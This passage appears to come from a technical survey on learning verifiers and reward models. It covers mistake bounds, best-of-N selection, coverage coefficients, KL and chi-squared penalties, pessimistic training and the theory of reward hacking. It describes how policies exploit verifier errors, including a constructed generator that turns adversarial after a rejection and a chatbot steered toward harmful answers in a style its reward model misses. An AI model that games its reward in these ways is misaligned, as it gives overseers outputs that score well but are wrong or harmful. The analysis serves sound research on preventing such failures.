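If both kinds of mistake count equally, majority voting among the remaining candidates makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. A learner that may never make a soundness mistake can make as many as |H| − 1 mistakes in the worst case. Between these extremes, the learner may be allowed up to s soundness mistakes. Balcan and colleagues show that the best learner then makes at most m mistakes in total, where m is the largest integer for which the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, i), for i from 0 to s + 1, is at most |H|. For a million candidates this gives the following limits.

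| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

When the remaining candidates disagree about a step, the optimal learner can either reject or accept it. If it wrongly rejects the step, it makes a completeness mistake, the candidates that accept the step remain, and the budget stays the same. If it wrongly accepts the step, it makes a soundness mistake, the candidates that reject the step remain, and the budget falls by one. The learner calculates how many further mistakes an adversary could force in each case and makes the choice with the smaller number.

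How much allowing soundness mistakes reduces the total number of mistakes depends on the class. If each of n candidates rejects exactly one step, a different one for each, allowing a single soundness mistake cuts the total from n − 1 to 1. In intersection-closed classes such as the axiom example, allowing soundness mistakes does not reduce the total, because a sound learner is already optimal. In a third class, candidates accept a step if it lies in the span of the problem's vectors and one hidden vector in d dimensions. An adversary can force infinitely many mistakes on a learner allowed fewer than d − 1 soundness mistakes, while a learner allowed d − 1 can keep its total to d − 1. For this class, it is impossible to learn a perfectly sound verifier with any useful level of completeness.

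### From mistake bounds to a reliable generator

A limit on mistakes that holds for any sequence is useful because a generator's output changes with the verifier's verdicts. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues consider one or more fixed generators. They assume that, on most problems, at least one generator proposes a correct next step with probability at least α after any correct beginning. Without a verifier, a generator with α = 0.2 may complete a 20-step proof only about once in 10^14 attempts.

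With a verifier, the system instead proposes candidates for each step until the verifier accepts one, then moves to the next step. If the verifier accepts none within (1/α) · ln(NL/δ) rounds, where N is the number of generators and L the number of steps, the system answers "I don't know". With one generator, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the limit is 30 attempts per step. If the verifier made no mistakes, the system would complete the proof at least 95% of the time.

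To learn the verifier, the system runs on training problems while an expert labels the proposed steps, and the verifier updates after its mistakes. A learner that can make at most M_s soundness mistakes and M_c completeness mistakes passes through at most M_s + M_c versions that need testing. Over enough problems, at least one version must err rarely, because otherwise the mistakes would exceed their limits. A second batch of problems identifies such a version. With probability at least 1 − δ, the finished system returns a wrong proof on at most a fraction

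ε_s = ε · M_s / (M_s + M_c)

of new problems. It answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε + δ, plus the share of problems on which no generator is good enough.

For M_s = 1, M_c = 100 and ε = 0.1, at most one problem in a thousand gets a wrong proof, and up to about one in ten goes unanswered because of verifier mistakes. To label the first batch at δ = 0.05, the expert may have to judge 4.9 million steps, since the batch contains about 8,100 problems with up to 600 proposed steps each. If each problem has only a few correct proofs and somebody has collected them all, a program can judge the steps instead by looking them up.

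A verifier's error rates also depend on whose transcripts it learns from. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, and from then on proposes a particular wrong step half the time. A perfect verifier never triggers this behaviour, so m transcripts recorded with one contain no examples of it. A learner trained on those transcripts either rejects correct steps at a constant rate or makes soundness errors at a rate proportional to n/m, where n measures the size of the verifier class (its VC dimension, up to a constant). A learner trained on the transcripts its own verdicts produce reduces soundness errors to about 1/m and keeps completeness errors near n/m.

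This result is close to what the bound on the optimality gap requires, since ε_s limits FP for the system that people use. But the system's generators have fixed weights. If someone then trains the generator against the finished verifier, the test on fresh problems no longer applies, because it used the old generator. The limit on total mistakes still holds if the generator changes, but only while an expert keeps checking the verdicts and the verifier keeps learning from those checks.

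### When verifying is easier than generating

People can collect correct responses and train the policy to imitate them, instead of using labels to train a verifier. The choice depends partly on how much simpler the right verifier is than a good policy, a difference called the generation-verification gap.

A verifier fitted to a data set can't contain information about the task that the data set lacks. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a 2025 paper on fine-tuning, explains why reinforcement learning against a learned reward model can still do better than fitting the policy directly to the same data. If the right verifier is simple, a modest data set is enough to find it, and training then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple verifier. For example, if there are 1,024 candidate verifiers with one best policy each, the data need to single out one of only 1,024 policies,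 even if Π contains billions. Finding that policy takes computation but no further labels. The paper finds more support for this explanation than for the others it tests.

*On Learning Verifiers* gives one example where verifying is easier than generating and one where it is not. In the first, each problem is a logical formula satisfied by exactly one assignment of true and false values, and the response is that assignment. Checking an assignment is quick, but under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fast randomised algorithm can find the satisfying one for every formula. In the second, each problem has a single gold proof, and the verifier rejects a response at the first step that departs from it. Trying every possible step until the verifier accepts one, then repeating this for the next step, reproduces the proof. When there are few possible steps to try, learning to verify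 is therefore as hard as learning to generate.

Narrowing the search with a simple verifier helps only if the verifier accurately scores the policy that the search returns. The flawed verifier that accepts every step beginning with "clearly" is hardly more complex than h*, yet some of the policies that maximise its score write only wrong proofs.

### Imitation without maximum likelihood

Imitation usually means maximum likelihood, which chooses the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. According to *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), this can fail when we know only that r* belongs to a small class R of reward functions. A different imitation rule succeeds with a number of samples logarithmic in |R|.

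A simple example shows the failure. Suppose every prompt has 100 correct answers and the demonstrator always gives one of them, *a*. A rival function in R counts only *a* and one wrong answer, *b*, as correct. If we model each reward function as a policy that picks uniformly among the answers it counts as correct, a demonstration has probability 1/2 under the rival and 1/100 under r*. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival, and the resulting policy is wrong half the time, however many demonstrations there are.

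A weighting rule avoids this. The learner gives each function in R a weight of 1 and answers each prompt with the response that has the most support, meaning the total weight of the functions that count it as correct. When the demonstration arrives, the learner deletes the functions that count it as wrong. Among the rest, it doubles the weight of those that count its own answer as wrong. The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one. But the weight of r* doubles with every wrong answer, and it can't exceed the total, which starts at |R|. The learner therefore gives at most log₂|R| wrong answers, or 10 when R has 1,024 members, even though it is never told that an answer was wrong.

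Learning a sound verifier from the same kind of data, one correct response per prompt, can take a number of samples linear in the size of the class. Learning to judge every possible answer can therefore take exponentially more samples than learning to give one good answer. The weighting rule also needs no assumption about a verifier's accuracy on the final policy, because it never optimises against a single verifier and r* itself determines which answers count as wrong. It does assume that the demonstrator is always right and that R contains r*.

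### Imitation when some correct solutions are better

Demonstrations are less informative when correct solutions differ in quality. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for a model that may write up to B tokens. The reward is 0 for each token until the model reaches a correct solution and 1 for each token after that. A model that solves a problem after 300 of 1,000 tokens gets a total reward of about 700, and one that never solves it gets 0.

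An imitator learns from n correct solutions from an expert, while a verifier-based learner learns from n responses from the reference policy, each with its true reward. The expert's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy must be at most a fixed limit κ. This divergence is the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of the two policies' probabilities.

One of the theorem's two conditions concerns heterogeneity, σ, which measures how much the expected future reward varies with the model's choice of the next token, summed over the whole response. It is large when some correct solutions take far longer than others. In that case, every imitation method has a worst-case loss of at least order σ/√n, because n demonstrations are not enough to distinguish the expert from others that behave similarly but earn different rewards. Since σ can be as large as B, this loss can reach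 order B/√n.

The other condition is anti-concentration. On every problem, the reference policy must have probability at least c of earning σ√κ more than its own average. To see why this helps, read σ as the standard deviation of the reference policy's reward on that problem. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy within distance κ can beat the reference policy's average by more than σ√κ. A policy that reproduces only the responses above this threshold therefore does at least as well as the best expert, and it writes no response more than 1/c times as often as the reference policy does. Under this condition, Setlur and colleagues prove that a verifier-based method loses at most

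(1/c) · B · ln(|R|/δ) / n

against the best expert, up to constants and logarithms, where R is again the class of candidate reward functions. If n grows in proportion to B, this loss stays roughly constant while the imitator's grows with √B.

The advantage may appear only with many samples. With a million candidate verifiers, δ = 0.05 and c = 0.1, the verifier-based bound is 168 B/n, which falls below B/√n only after about 28,000 samples. With c = 0.5, it takes about 1,100. The hidden constants could change both numbers substantially, but the verifier approach clearly needs more samples when the reference policy rarely writes good solutions.

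The result also depends on rewarding speed. If a correct final answer earned 1 however long it took, an expert who always succeeded would have zero heterogeneity, and the lower bound on imitation would vanish. Setlur and colleagues argue that, as the token budget grows, the best nearby expert can keep improving only by solving new problems, so a method that keeps up with it must solve them too. This is plausible, but it makes the claim about accuracy depend on how the expert changes with the budget.

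In a controlled test, the paper gave a model five numbers and asked for a response containing a hidden five-token translation of them. The reference policy was a fine-tuned GPT2-xl, an older and fairly small language model. One copy learned to imitate correct responses sampled from the reference policy, and another learned by reinforcement learning against a verifier fitted to labelled responses. Reinforcement learning made better use of both additional data and longer responses, and its lead grew faster than linearly when both increased together. The test was designed to meet the theorem's two conditions, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common those conditions are. The paper relies for that on measurements of pre-trained models, which it reports are heterogeneous and often anti-concentrated.

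Setlur and colleagues bound the verifier's error only on responses from the reference policy and assume nothing about its accuracy on the final policy. Their method, a form of pessimism, keeps every reward function that fits the labels well and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score across them. Since r* is one of these functions, a policy's worst-case score never exceeds its true value, so the method cannot overestimate the value of the policy it returns. The remaining error is on the comparison policy and is at most 1/c times the error on the reference policy's responses. Ordinary reinforcement learning against one fitted verifier lacks this protection against overestimation, even with the same labels and verifier class.

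## From average verifier error to the optimality gap

People usually label responses from the reference policy, so what they can estimate is the verifier's average error on those responses:

ε_ref² = E[(v(x, y) − r*(x, y))²], with x drawn from μ and y from π_ref.

For pass-or-fail scores, ε_ref is the share of the reference policy's responses that the verifier misgrades. But π* and π̂ may generate those responses with very different probabilities from the reference policy, so bounding the optimality gap with ε_ref requires a measure of how much these probabilities differ.

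### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C^π = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], with x drawn from μ and y from π.

The ratio is how many times as often π writes a response as π_ref does, and C^π is the average of this ratio over the responses π writes. It is 1 for the reference policy and larger for every other policy. On the median task, a policy that always writes program A has a coefficient of 1/0.30, or about 3.3. The trained policy in the table has a coefficient of 0.28²/0.30 + 0.70²/0.20 + 0.02²/0.40, or about 2.7.

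The coefficient turns an average over the reference policy's responses into a bound for another policy, a step known as a change of measure. Take one prompt and let Δ(y) be the absolute difference between v and r* on response y. The verifier's average absolute error on π's responses is

Σ π(y) Δ(y) = Σ [π(y)/√π_ref(y)] · [√π_ref(y) · Δ(y)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factors' sum of squares times the square root of the second factors' sum of squares. The first sum of squares here is C^π and the second is ε_ref². The same step works when the sum also runs over prompts, so

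|J_v(π) − J(π)| ≤ √(C^π · ε_ref²).

Write C* for the coefficient of π* and Ĉ for that of π̂. Using the inequality in the left and right brackets of the three-term identity gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C* · ε_ref²) + √(Ĉ · ε_ref²) + ε_opt.

For pass-or-fail scores, the same argument applies separately to false negatives (FN) and false positives (FP), and gives FN(π*) ≤ √(C* · FN(π_ref)) and FP(π̂) ≤ √(Ĉ · FP(π_ref)). On the median task, the false-positive bound is √(2.7 × 0.20), or 0.74, close to the true value of 0.70. The false-negative bound is much looser, at 0.58 when the true value is 0, because the average error doesn't show which correct programs the suite rejects.

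### Coverage of the best policy and of the trained policy

The base model and the task determine C* before training starts. If r* is pass-or-fail, the always-correct policy with the smallest coefficient is the reference policy restricted to its correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. This policy can serve as π* if Π contains it. If a share p of the reference policy's responses to a prompt is correct, the restricted policy's coefficient on that prompt is 1/p. For example, if the base model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, the coefficient is 50.

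Hard prompts dominate the average. If p is 0.5 on 99% of prompts and 0.0001 on the rest, C* is about 102, and one prompt that π_ref can never solve makes it infinite. In such cases, it is better to leave the hard prompts out of the calculation and add their share of μ to the bound. In this example, that lowers the coefficient to about 2 and adds 0.01 to the bound.

Ĉ depends on the training algorithm. Unrestricted maximisation of the verifier's score can make it enormous, while some algorithms deliberately keep it small.

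Because of the square root, these bounds are small only when the verifier's error is very small. To keep one term below 0.05 with a coefficient of 100, the verifier may misgrade at most 0.0025% of reference responses. Establishing that at 95% confidence requires about 120,000 labelled responses, all of which the verifier must grade correctly.

A stricter coverage condition gives a better bound. Let C∞ be the largest value of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses. The average absolute error under π is then at most C∞ times the average absolute error under π_ref. For pass-or-fail scores, this bound is C∞ · ε_ref², with no square root. If C∞ is 100, the term is now 0.05 when the verifier misgrades 0.05% of responses from π_ref, and about 6,000 labeled responses with no grading errors are enough to establish that rate.

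But a single response can make C∞ very large. Suppose a policy behaves like π_ref except that it writes one particular response once per thousand, while π_ref writes it once per million. The policy's worst-case ratio is 1,000, but its coverage coefficient is only about 2.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) treats the distribution of labelled responses as a choice, so they need not come from π_ref. Its theorem covers training with a penalty for moving away from π_ref, and bounds the loss using a coverage factor and the error that remains after people recalibrate a judge on the labelled responses. These responses must cover a path of policies from the one training returns to the one it would return with the true reward. The remaining error enters the bound as a variance, so adding a constant to every score again has no effect on the bound.

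### One overrated response

A single wrong response can make the bound on the verifier's overestimate hold with equality. Suppose π_ref generates a certain wrong response to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, and the verifier scores it 1 although its true reward is 0. Every other score is correct, and the best response has a true reward of 0.9.

The average squared error is only 0.0001, but the policy that maximises the verifier's score always writes the wrong response, so its verifier value is 1 and its true value is 0. Its coverage coefficient is 10,000, and √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, which equals the gap between the two values.

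Best-of-N returns the wrong response whenever it is among the N draws. To also compute the true value, suppose π_ref writes the best response 10% of the time and all remaining responses are worth 0.5.

| N | Chance of returning the wrong response | Verifier value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.761 | 0.760 |
| 58 | 0.6% | 0.900 | 0.894 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.901 | 0.891 |
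| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.910 | 0.814 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.963 | 0.331 |

The true value peaks at N = 58 and then falls, while the verifier value keeps rising, so the verifier scores alone give no reason to stop at 58.

### A lower bound for every algorithm

Huang and colleagues, in the best-of-N paper, prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of this kind in general. Their lower bound applies to any reference policy and any coverage level C* from 16 up to the largest that a policy can have. For every algorithm, there is a true reward function, a verifier with average squared error at most ε_ref² and a comparison policy with coefficient at most C* for which

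J(π*) − J(π̂) ≥ ¼ · √(C* · ε_ref²).

Suppose that the verifier scores every response 0.4, and that responses *a* and *b* each have a reference probability of 1 in 2,500. In one possible world, *a* has a true score of 0.9, and in another, *b* does. The verifier is exact on all other responses, so its average squared error is 0.5²/2,500, or 0.0001, in both worlds.

The scores are identical in the two worlds, so an algorithm must behave the same way in both. It writes at least one of *a* and *b* no more than half the time. In the world where that response is the good one, the algorithm loses at least 0.25 compared with a policy that always writes it. Drawing and scoring more responses doesn't help, because only a label on *a* or *b* would distinguish the two worlds.

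Here the verifier fails to recognise the best response, whereas in the previous example it overrated a bad one. An algorithm can limit the harm from overrated responses by keeping Ĉ small, but it can't recover information about good responses that is missing from the scores. The term √(C* · ε_ref²) therefore remains, up to a constant factor, however small Ĉ is.

### Best-of-N has a best N

By a union bound, best-of-N returns any response at most N times as often as π_ref does, so its coverage coefficient Ĉ is at most N. The verifier therefore overrates the best-of-N policy by at most √(N · ε_ref²). A small N limits this error, but the N samples may not include the good responses that π* would produce.

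For rewards between 0 and 1, and once N is at least a constant multiple of C* · ln(1/ε_ref), Huang and colleagues bound the loss of best-of-N, up to a constant factor, by

C* · ln(1/ε_ref) / N + √(N · ε_ref²).

The first term falls as N grows and the second rises. Ignoring constants, they are equal at

N = (C* · ln(1/ε_ref) / ε_ref)^(2/3).

With ε_ref = 0.01 and C* = 10, as in the table above, this gives N = 277 and makes each term 0.17. By comparison, √(C* · ε_ref²) is 0.03.

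Better analysis can't remove this difference in general. For large N, Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-N loses about √(N · ε_ref²), up to logarithmic factors, even though π_ref covers π* well. For every N, they also find a problem on which it loses about ε_ref^(2/3). At ε_ref = 0.01, this second loss is about 0.046, compared with 0.01 for a method whose loss is proportional to ε_ref. The difficulty arises because raising N to find better responses also exposes the method to rarer ones, on which the verifier may be badly wrong.

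Best-of-N does better if π* has a small worst-case ratio C∞. The first term then becomes exp(−N/C∞), which shrinks much faster, so a smaller N is enough. In the example, C∞ is 10, so the recommended N is about 10 · ln(100), or 46. The true optimum is 58. The resulting loss matches the lower bound up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

How bad this is also depends on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) judges a method by its win rate, meaning how often its responses beat a competitor's, and finds best-of-N optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Win rate doesn't measure how much worse a losing response is. In the example, a response worth 0 and one worth 0.89 would both lose to one worth 0.9. For a user who needs a working program, expected reward is usually more relevant.

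### Best-of-N in experiments

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K, on college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, and on 512 harder problems from the MATH data set. For each question, they generated about 20,000 responses from a base model and repeatedly drew subsamples of size N. They used a learned reward model to choose a response from each subsample. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

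With OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as N increased, while the reward model's score kept rising. The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, at N = 8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
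| Armo-RM | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The standard errors are about 1 point on GSM8K, 4 on MATH and 6 on MMLU, so the drop in accuracy with OASST on GSM8K is clear, but the drop on MMLU could be chance. The three larger reward models improved accuracy on every task, usually by far more than the standard error, even with thousands of candidates. In some combinations accuracy never declined as N grew, which Huang and colleagues attribute to responses that resemble the reward model's training data.

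They also point out that these tasks favour best-of-N. When r* is pass-or-fail, an optimal policy can keep the reference policy's correct responses in their original proportions, in which case its worst-case ratio on each prompt equals its coverage coefficient. They expect best-of-N to do worse when r* also depends on the quality of the proof, which is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

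A weak reward model does less damage when selection is less greedy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a soft version of best-of-N, which doesn't always return the top-scoring response. In the paper's experiments, the soft version reduced the decline seen in ordinary best-of-N with a weak reward model. The paper's regret bound for ordinary best-of-N grows with the uniform error, so the bound is of little use for imperfect test suites.

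### Which data make a low average error sufficient

In a LessWrong post about their conference paper, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term error-regret mismatch for cases where a verifier is accurate on its training data but a policy that is optimal under the verifier has a large true loss. They ask which data distributions rule this out.

Their definition of a safe data distribution fixes a tolerated error ε_abs and a tolerated loss L. The error is the average absolute difference between v and r* on the distribution, divided by the range of r*. The loss is how far a policy's true value falls below the best policy's, as a fraction of the difference in true value between the best and worst policies. A distribution is safe if, for every verifier with error at most ε_abs on it, every policy that maximises the verifier's value loses less than L.

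Any distribution that gives every response a positive probability is safe if ε_abs is small enough. To see why for a single prompt with true rewards between 0 and 1, suppose the verifier scores some response at least as high as the best one, even though the true reward of that response is lower by L. The errors on these two responses must add up to at least L. If the data distribution gives every response a probability of at least p_min, the average error is at least p_min · L, so a smaller average error rules this mistake out. For tasks with many steps, Fluri and colleagues prove a similar condition with extra factors for the discount and the scale of the rewards, and show that it is tight up to a factor of √2.

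The condition is useless in practice because p_min is so small. If the rarest response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and L is 0.1, the error must be below 0.00001. The verifier in the earlier example misjudged one response in 10,000, so its error is about ten times too large. There are about 10^470 possible programs of 100 tokens, so for these programs p_min is at most about 10^−470.

If ε_abs is fixed in advance, many distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some bad policy writes only responses whose total probability in the data is below ε_abs. A verifier can then give all of those responses the highest score, and its average error will hardly change. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its reward model may have learned to penalise harmful answers in ordinary English, but not those with a cat emoji in place of every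 space. Training can then steer the chatbot towards that style.

Collecting labels for the missing style doesn't solve the problem if there are many styles. Suppose there are at least 1/ε_abs bad policies (100 if the tolerated error ε_abs is 1%), no two of which ever write the same response. The probabilities of their responses in the data add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's responses have a total probability of at most ε_abs. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is safe in this case.

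They also give an exact test for safety, which is a list of linear inequalities that the data probabilities must satisfy. But computing the inequalities requires the true reward function, so the test works only in toy problems.

### Why a KL penalty doesn't restore the guarantee

Training against a learned reward model usually includes a penalty for moving away from π_ref. The standard penalty is β times the KL divergence, the average logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over π's responses. This penalty might stop the policy from moving to rare, overrated responses.

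Fluri and colleagues show that a low average verifier error does not guarantee a small optimality gap. If every prompt has at least one poor response that the reference policy π_ref generates rarely enough, then there is a reward model that predicts human preferences between π_ref's responses almost perfectly, yet leads KL-penalised training to a policy with a loss of at least L. This condition is easy to meet because a language model gives almost all possible responses a tiny probability.

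This is because the penalised optimum gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(v(y)/β). For a response with reference probability p to receive a substantial share of the probability, the verifier must overrate it by roughly β · ln(1/p). This adds only about p · β · ln(1/p) to the average error, which shrinks towards zero as p does, so a smaller average error is enough to overcome the penalty when the response is rarer.

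These results depend heavily on β and on the range of the scores. In the earlier example, the wrong response scores 1. With β = 0.1, the penalty keeps that response's share at 0.2%, and the true value is 0.84. With β = 0.01, the share rises to 96% and the true value falls to 0.04. If the verifier's scores have no upper limit, even the stronger penalty can fail. At β = 0.1, a wrong response that scores 1.83 gets a share of about 90%, although the average absolute error is still below 0.0002.

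Capping the scores therefore helps more than the theorem might suggest, because the theorem allows a reward model's error on a single response to be arbitrarily large. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely as it is under π_ref. A wrong response with a reference probability of one in a billion is then harmless on its own, but a large group of them might not be.

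Fluri and colleagues also show that penalised training produces a better policy than π_ref if the data cover everything and the error is small enough, unless π_ref was already optimal for the penalised true objective. This guarantee is weaker than near-optimality, and the error it requires may again be impossibly small. Huang and colleagues show that, on some problems, a KL penalty cannot achieve a loss of order √(C* · ε_ref²) for any choice of β.

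### Verifiers that nobody can hack

Besides a small gap at the end of training, one could require that raising the verifier value never lowers the true value along the way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

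A verifier can rank every response correctly and still give the worse of two policies a higher value. Suppose responses *a*, *b* and *c* have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the verifier gives them 1, 0.5 and 0. A policy that always writes *b* has a true value of 0.6 and a verifier value of 0.5. A policy that writes *a* 55% of the time and *c* 45% of the time has a value of 0.55 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the verifier value and lowers the true value.

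Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable on large sets of policies. Their theorem applies to any set that contains an open set, meaning some policy and every sufficiently small change to its probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable verifier either ranks all policies exactly as r* does or gives them all the same value. For a single prompt, J and J_v are linear in the policy's probabilities. If they increase in different directions, some small change to the probabilities raises one and lowers the other.

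Considering only policies within a fixed distance of the best value doesn't help, because this set also contains an open set. For one prompt with pass-or-fail scores, a verifier that ranks all policies as r* does must agree with r* on every response, so a single mistake makes it hackable.

For any finite set of policies, such as 100 saved checkpoints, the original paper instead claimed that if at least two of the policies are genuinely different, then every true reward has an unhackable verifier that is neither constant nor equivalent to r*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line.

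Two checkpoints with different true values show why the correction is necessary. If a verifier gives them different values, it either ranks them as r* does, which makes it equivalent to r*, or reverses the ranking, which makes it hackable. The 2026 paper calls the correction minor. It doesn't affect the theorem about open sets, which the paper rederives as a special case of a more general result. Even when corrected, the theorem on finite sets shows only that some unhackable verifier exists, not that a particular test suite is one.

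Unhackability also does not depend on how much the true value falls. In the example with three responses, the response the verifier scores highest is also the best one, so the optimality gap is zero at the end of training, even though the pair is hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a more lenient definition for learned models of an environment, which counts a reversal only if both value differences exceed a threshold.

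The same idea works for verifiers. If J_v is within d of J for each of two policies and the verifier reverses their order, the policies' differences in J and in J_v can't both exceed d. By the change of measure, d is at most √(c · ε_ref²) for policies with a coverage coefficient of at most c. With ε_ref² = 0.0001 and c = 25, any two policies whose order is reversed differ by at most 0.05 in at least one of J and J_v. A small average error therefore rules out reversals with large differences in both J and J_v among policies that stay close to π_ref, but it can't rule out small reversals.

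### How much the worst cases matter

One could object that these negative results all assume the worst possible combination of true reward and verifier, and that nobody trains against a verifier designed to fail. Fluri and colleagues largely accept this. Their definition counts a distribution as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. They say that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and they leave open how far their results explain failures in practice. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking.

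The best-of-N experiments partly support the reply. Three of the four reward models raised accuracy on every task at N = 8,192, which their average error alone would not have guaranteed. The lower bounds are therefore poor predictions of a typical run.

But the reply doesn't justify a guarantee based on average error alone. If we know only a verifier's average error and the coverage of π*, the verifier could still be one of the bad ones. Ruling that out requires more information, such as a bound on Ĉ or evidence about where the errors lie.

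The failures can also occur when the verifier's errors are accidental, because optimisation favours overrated responses. Suppose a prompt has a million possible wrong responses, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the top score. About 100 of them will get it, and a policy can maximise the score by always giving any one of them.

A real procedure is more likely to find such a response the more widely it searches. An audit of 1,000 labelled responses from π_ref has a 9.5% chance of including the wrong response from the earlier example. Best-of-N with N = 10,000 has a 63% chance of sampling that response, and always returns it when it is sampled.

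## Keeping the policy where the verifier is accurate

A small average error on π_ref's responses guarantees little about the verifier's error on other responses, so the methods in this section limit how far training moves the policy from π_ref, or lower the scores of responses for which the labels give little evidence. The second approach is called pessimism, and the method of Setlur and colleagues, described earlier, also uses it.

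### Scoring each policy by its worst case

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study verifiers fitted to pairwise comparisons. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in true reward. The true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their example has one prompt, four responses and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. Negative rewards cause no problem because only differences in reward affect the comparisons.

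| Response | Features | True reward | Score with fitted weights w₁, w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 1 | −0.9 | w₁ + w₂ |
| a₂ | 1, 0 | −1.0 | w₁ |
| a₃ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0, 1 | 0.1 | w₂ |

The data consist of n − 1 comparisons between a₁ and a₂, and a single comparison between a₂ and a₃. The n − 1 comparisons give a precise estimate of w₂, but the estimate of w₁ depends on the single comparison. The labeller prefers a₂ to a₃ with probability 27%, although a₂ is worse. When this happens, the maximum likelihood estimate of w₁ is positive, so a₁ or a₂ gets the highest score, and choosing either loses at least 1 compared with a₄.

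In the theorem, the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The published proof uses an approximation that requires n above 500, but the result also holds for smaller samples. With these samples, w₁ is still positive unless a₁ wins more than 80% of at least six comparisons with a₂. The probability of that is at most about 2%, so the expected loss is at least 0.26 at any sample size.

The pessimistic method replaces the fitted verifier with a confidence set, which contains every weight vector close enough to the fitted one. The set extends further in directions with fewer comparisons, and is just large enough to contain the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The method scores each policy by the lowest value that any weight vector in the set gives it, then returns the policy with the highest score.

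In the example, the set is wide along w₁ and narrow along w₂, so a₁ and a₂ have poor worst-case scores, while the worst-case score of a₄ depends only on w₂. The method chooses a₄, or a₃ while there is too little data to tell the two apart, and its loss shrinks as 1/√n.

To see why only π* needs coverage, write J_low(π) for the worst-case value of π and split the optimality gap as before:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J_low(π*)] + [J_low(π*) − J_low(π̂)] + [J_low(π̂) − J(π̂)].

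The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises J_low. The right bracket is at most zero whenever the set contains the true weights, as in Setlur and colleagues' method. The optimality gap is then at most the left bracket, which measures how uncertain the value of π* is given the data. If the confidence set is wide for some other policy, this only lowers that policy's score.

Coverage here depends on features. No comparison includes a₄, so its coverage coefficient under the labelled responses is infinite. But a₄ and a₃ differ in the same feature as a₁ and a₂, so comparing a₁ with a₂ shows how good a₄ is. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this method by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same feature coverage.

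This method requires knowing that the features capture r* and knowing an upper bound on the size of the true weights, which sets the radius of the confidence set. Comparisons on familiar responses can't confirm either assumption for unfamiliar ones. If the reward function is nonlinear, the paper's error bound includes a term that doesn't vanish as n grows, and if it is a neural network, it may not be possible to implement the algorithm directly.

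### A penalty on coverage

A simpler form of pessimism keeps one verifier and subtracts a penalty that grows with the policy's coverage coefficient. Training maximises

J_v(π) − (β/2) · (C^π − 1),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity C^π − 1 is the chi-squared divergence of π from π_ref.

Suppose π̂ maximises this objective over a class that contains π*. Its penalised value is then at least that of π*, so

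J_v(π*) − J_v(π̂) ≤ (β/2) · (C* − Ĉ).

Putting this into the three-term identity, together with the change of measure for the other two brackets, gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C* · ε_ref + (β/2) · C* + [√Ĉ · ε_ref − (β/2) · Ĉ].

The last bracket contains the unknown coverage of the trained policy. Its first part grows with the square root of Ĉ and its second part falls in proportion to Ĉ, so the bracket can never exceed ε_ref²/(2β), whatever Ĉ turns out to be. Therefore

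J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C* · ε_ref + βC*/2 + ε_ref²/(2β).

A large β raises the second term because it prevents the policy from reaching π*, while a small β raises the third because it lets the policy exploit verifier errors. At β = ε_ref/√C*, the whole bound is 2 · √(C* · ε_ref²), which is eight times the lower bound that applies to every algorithm.

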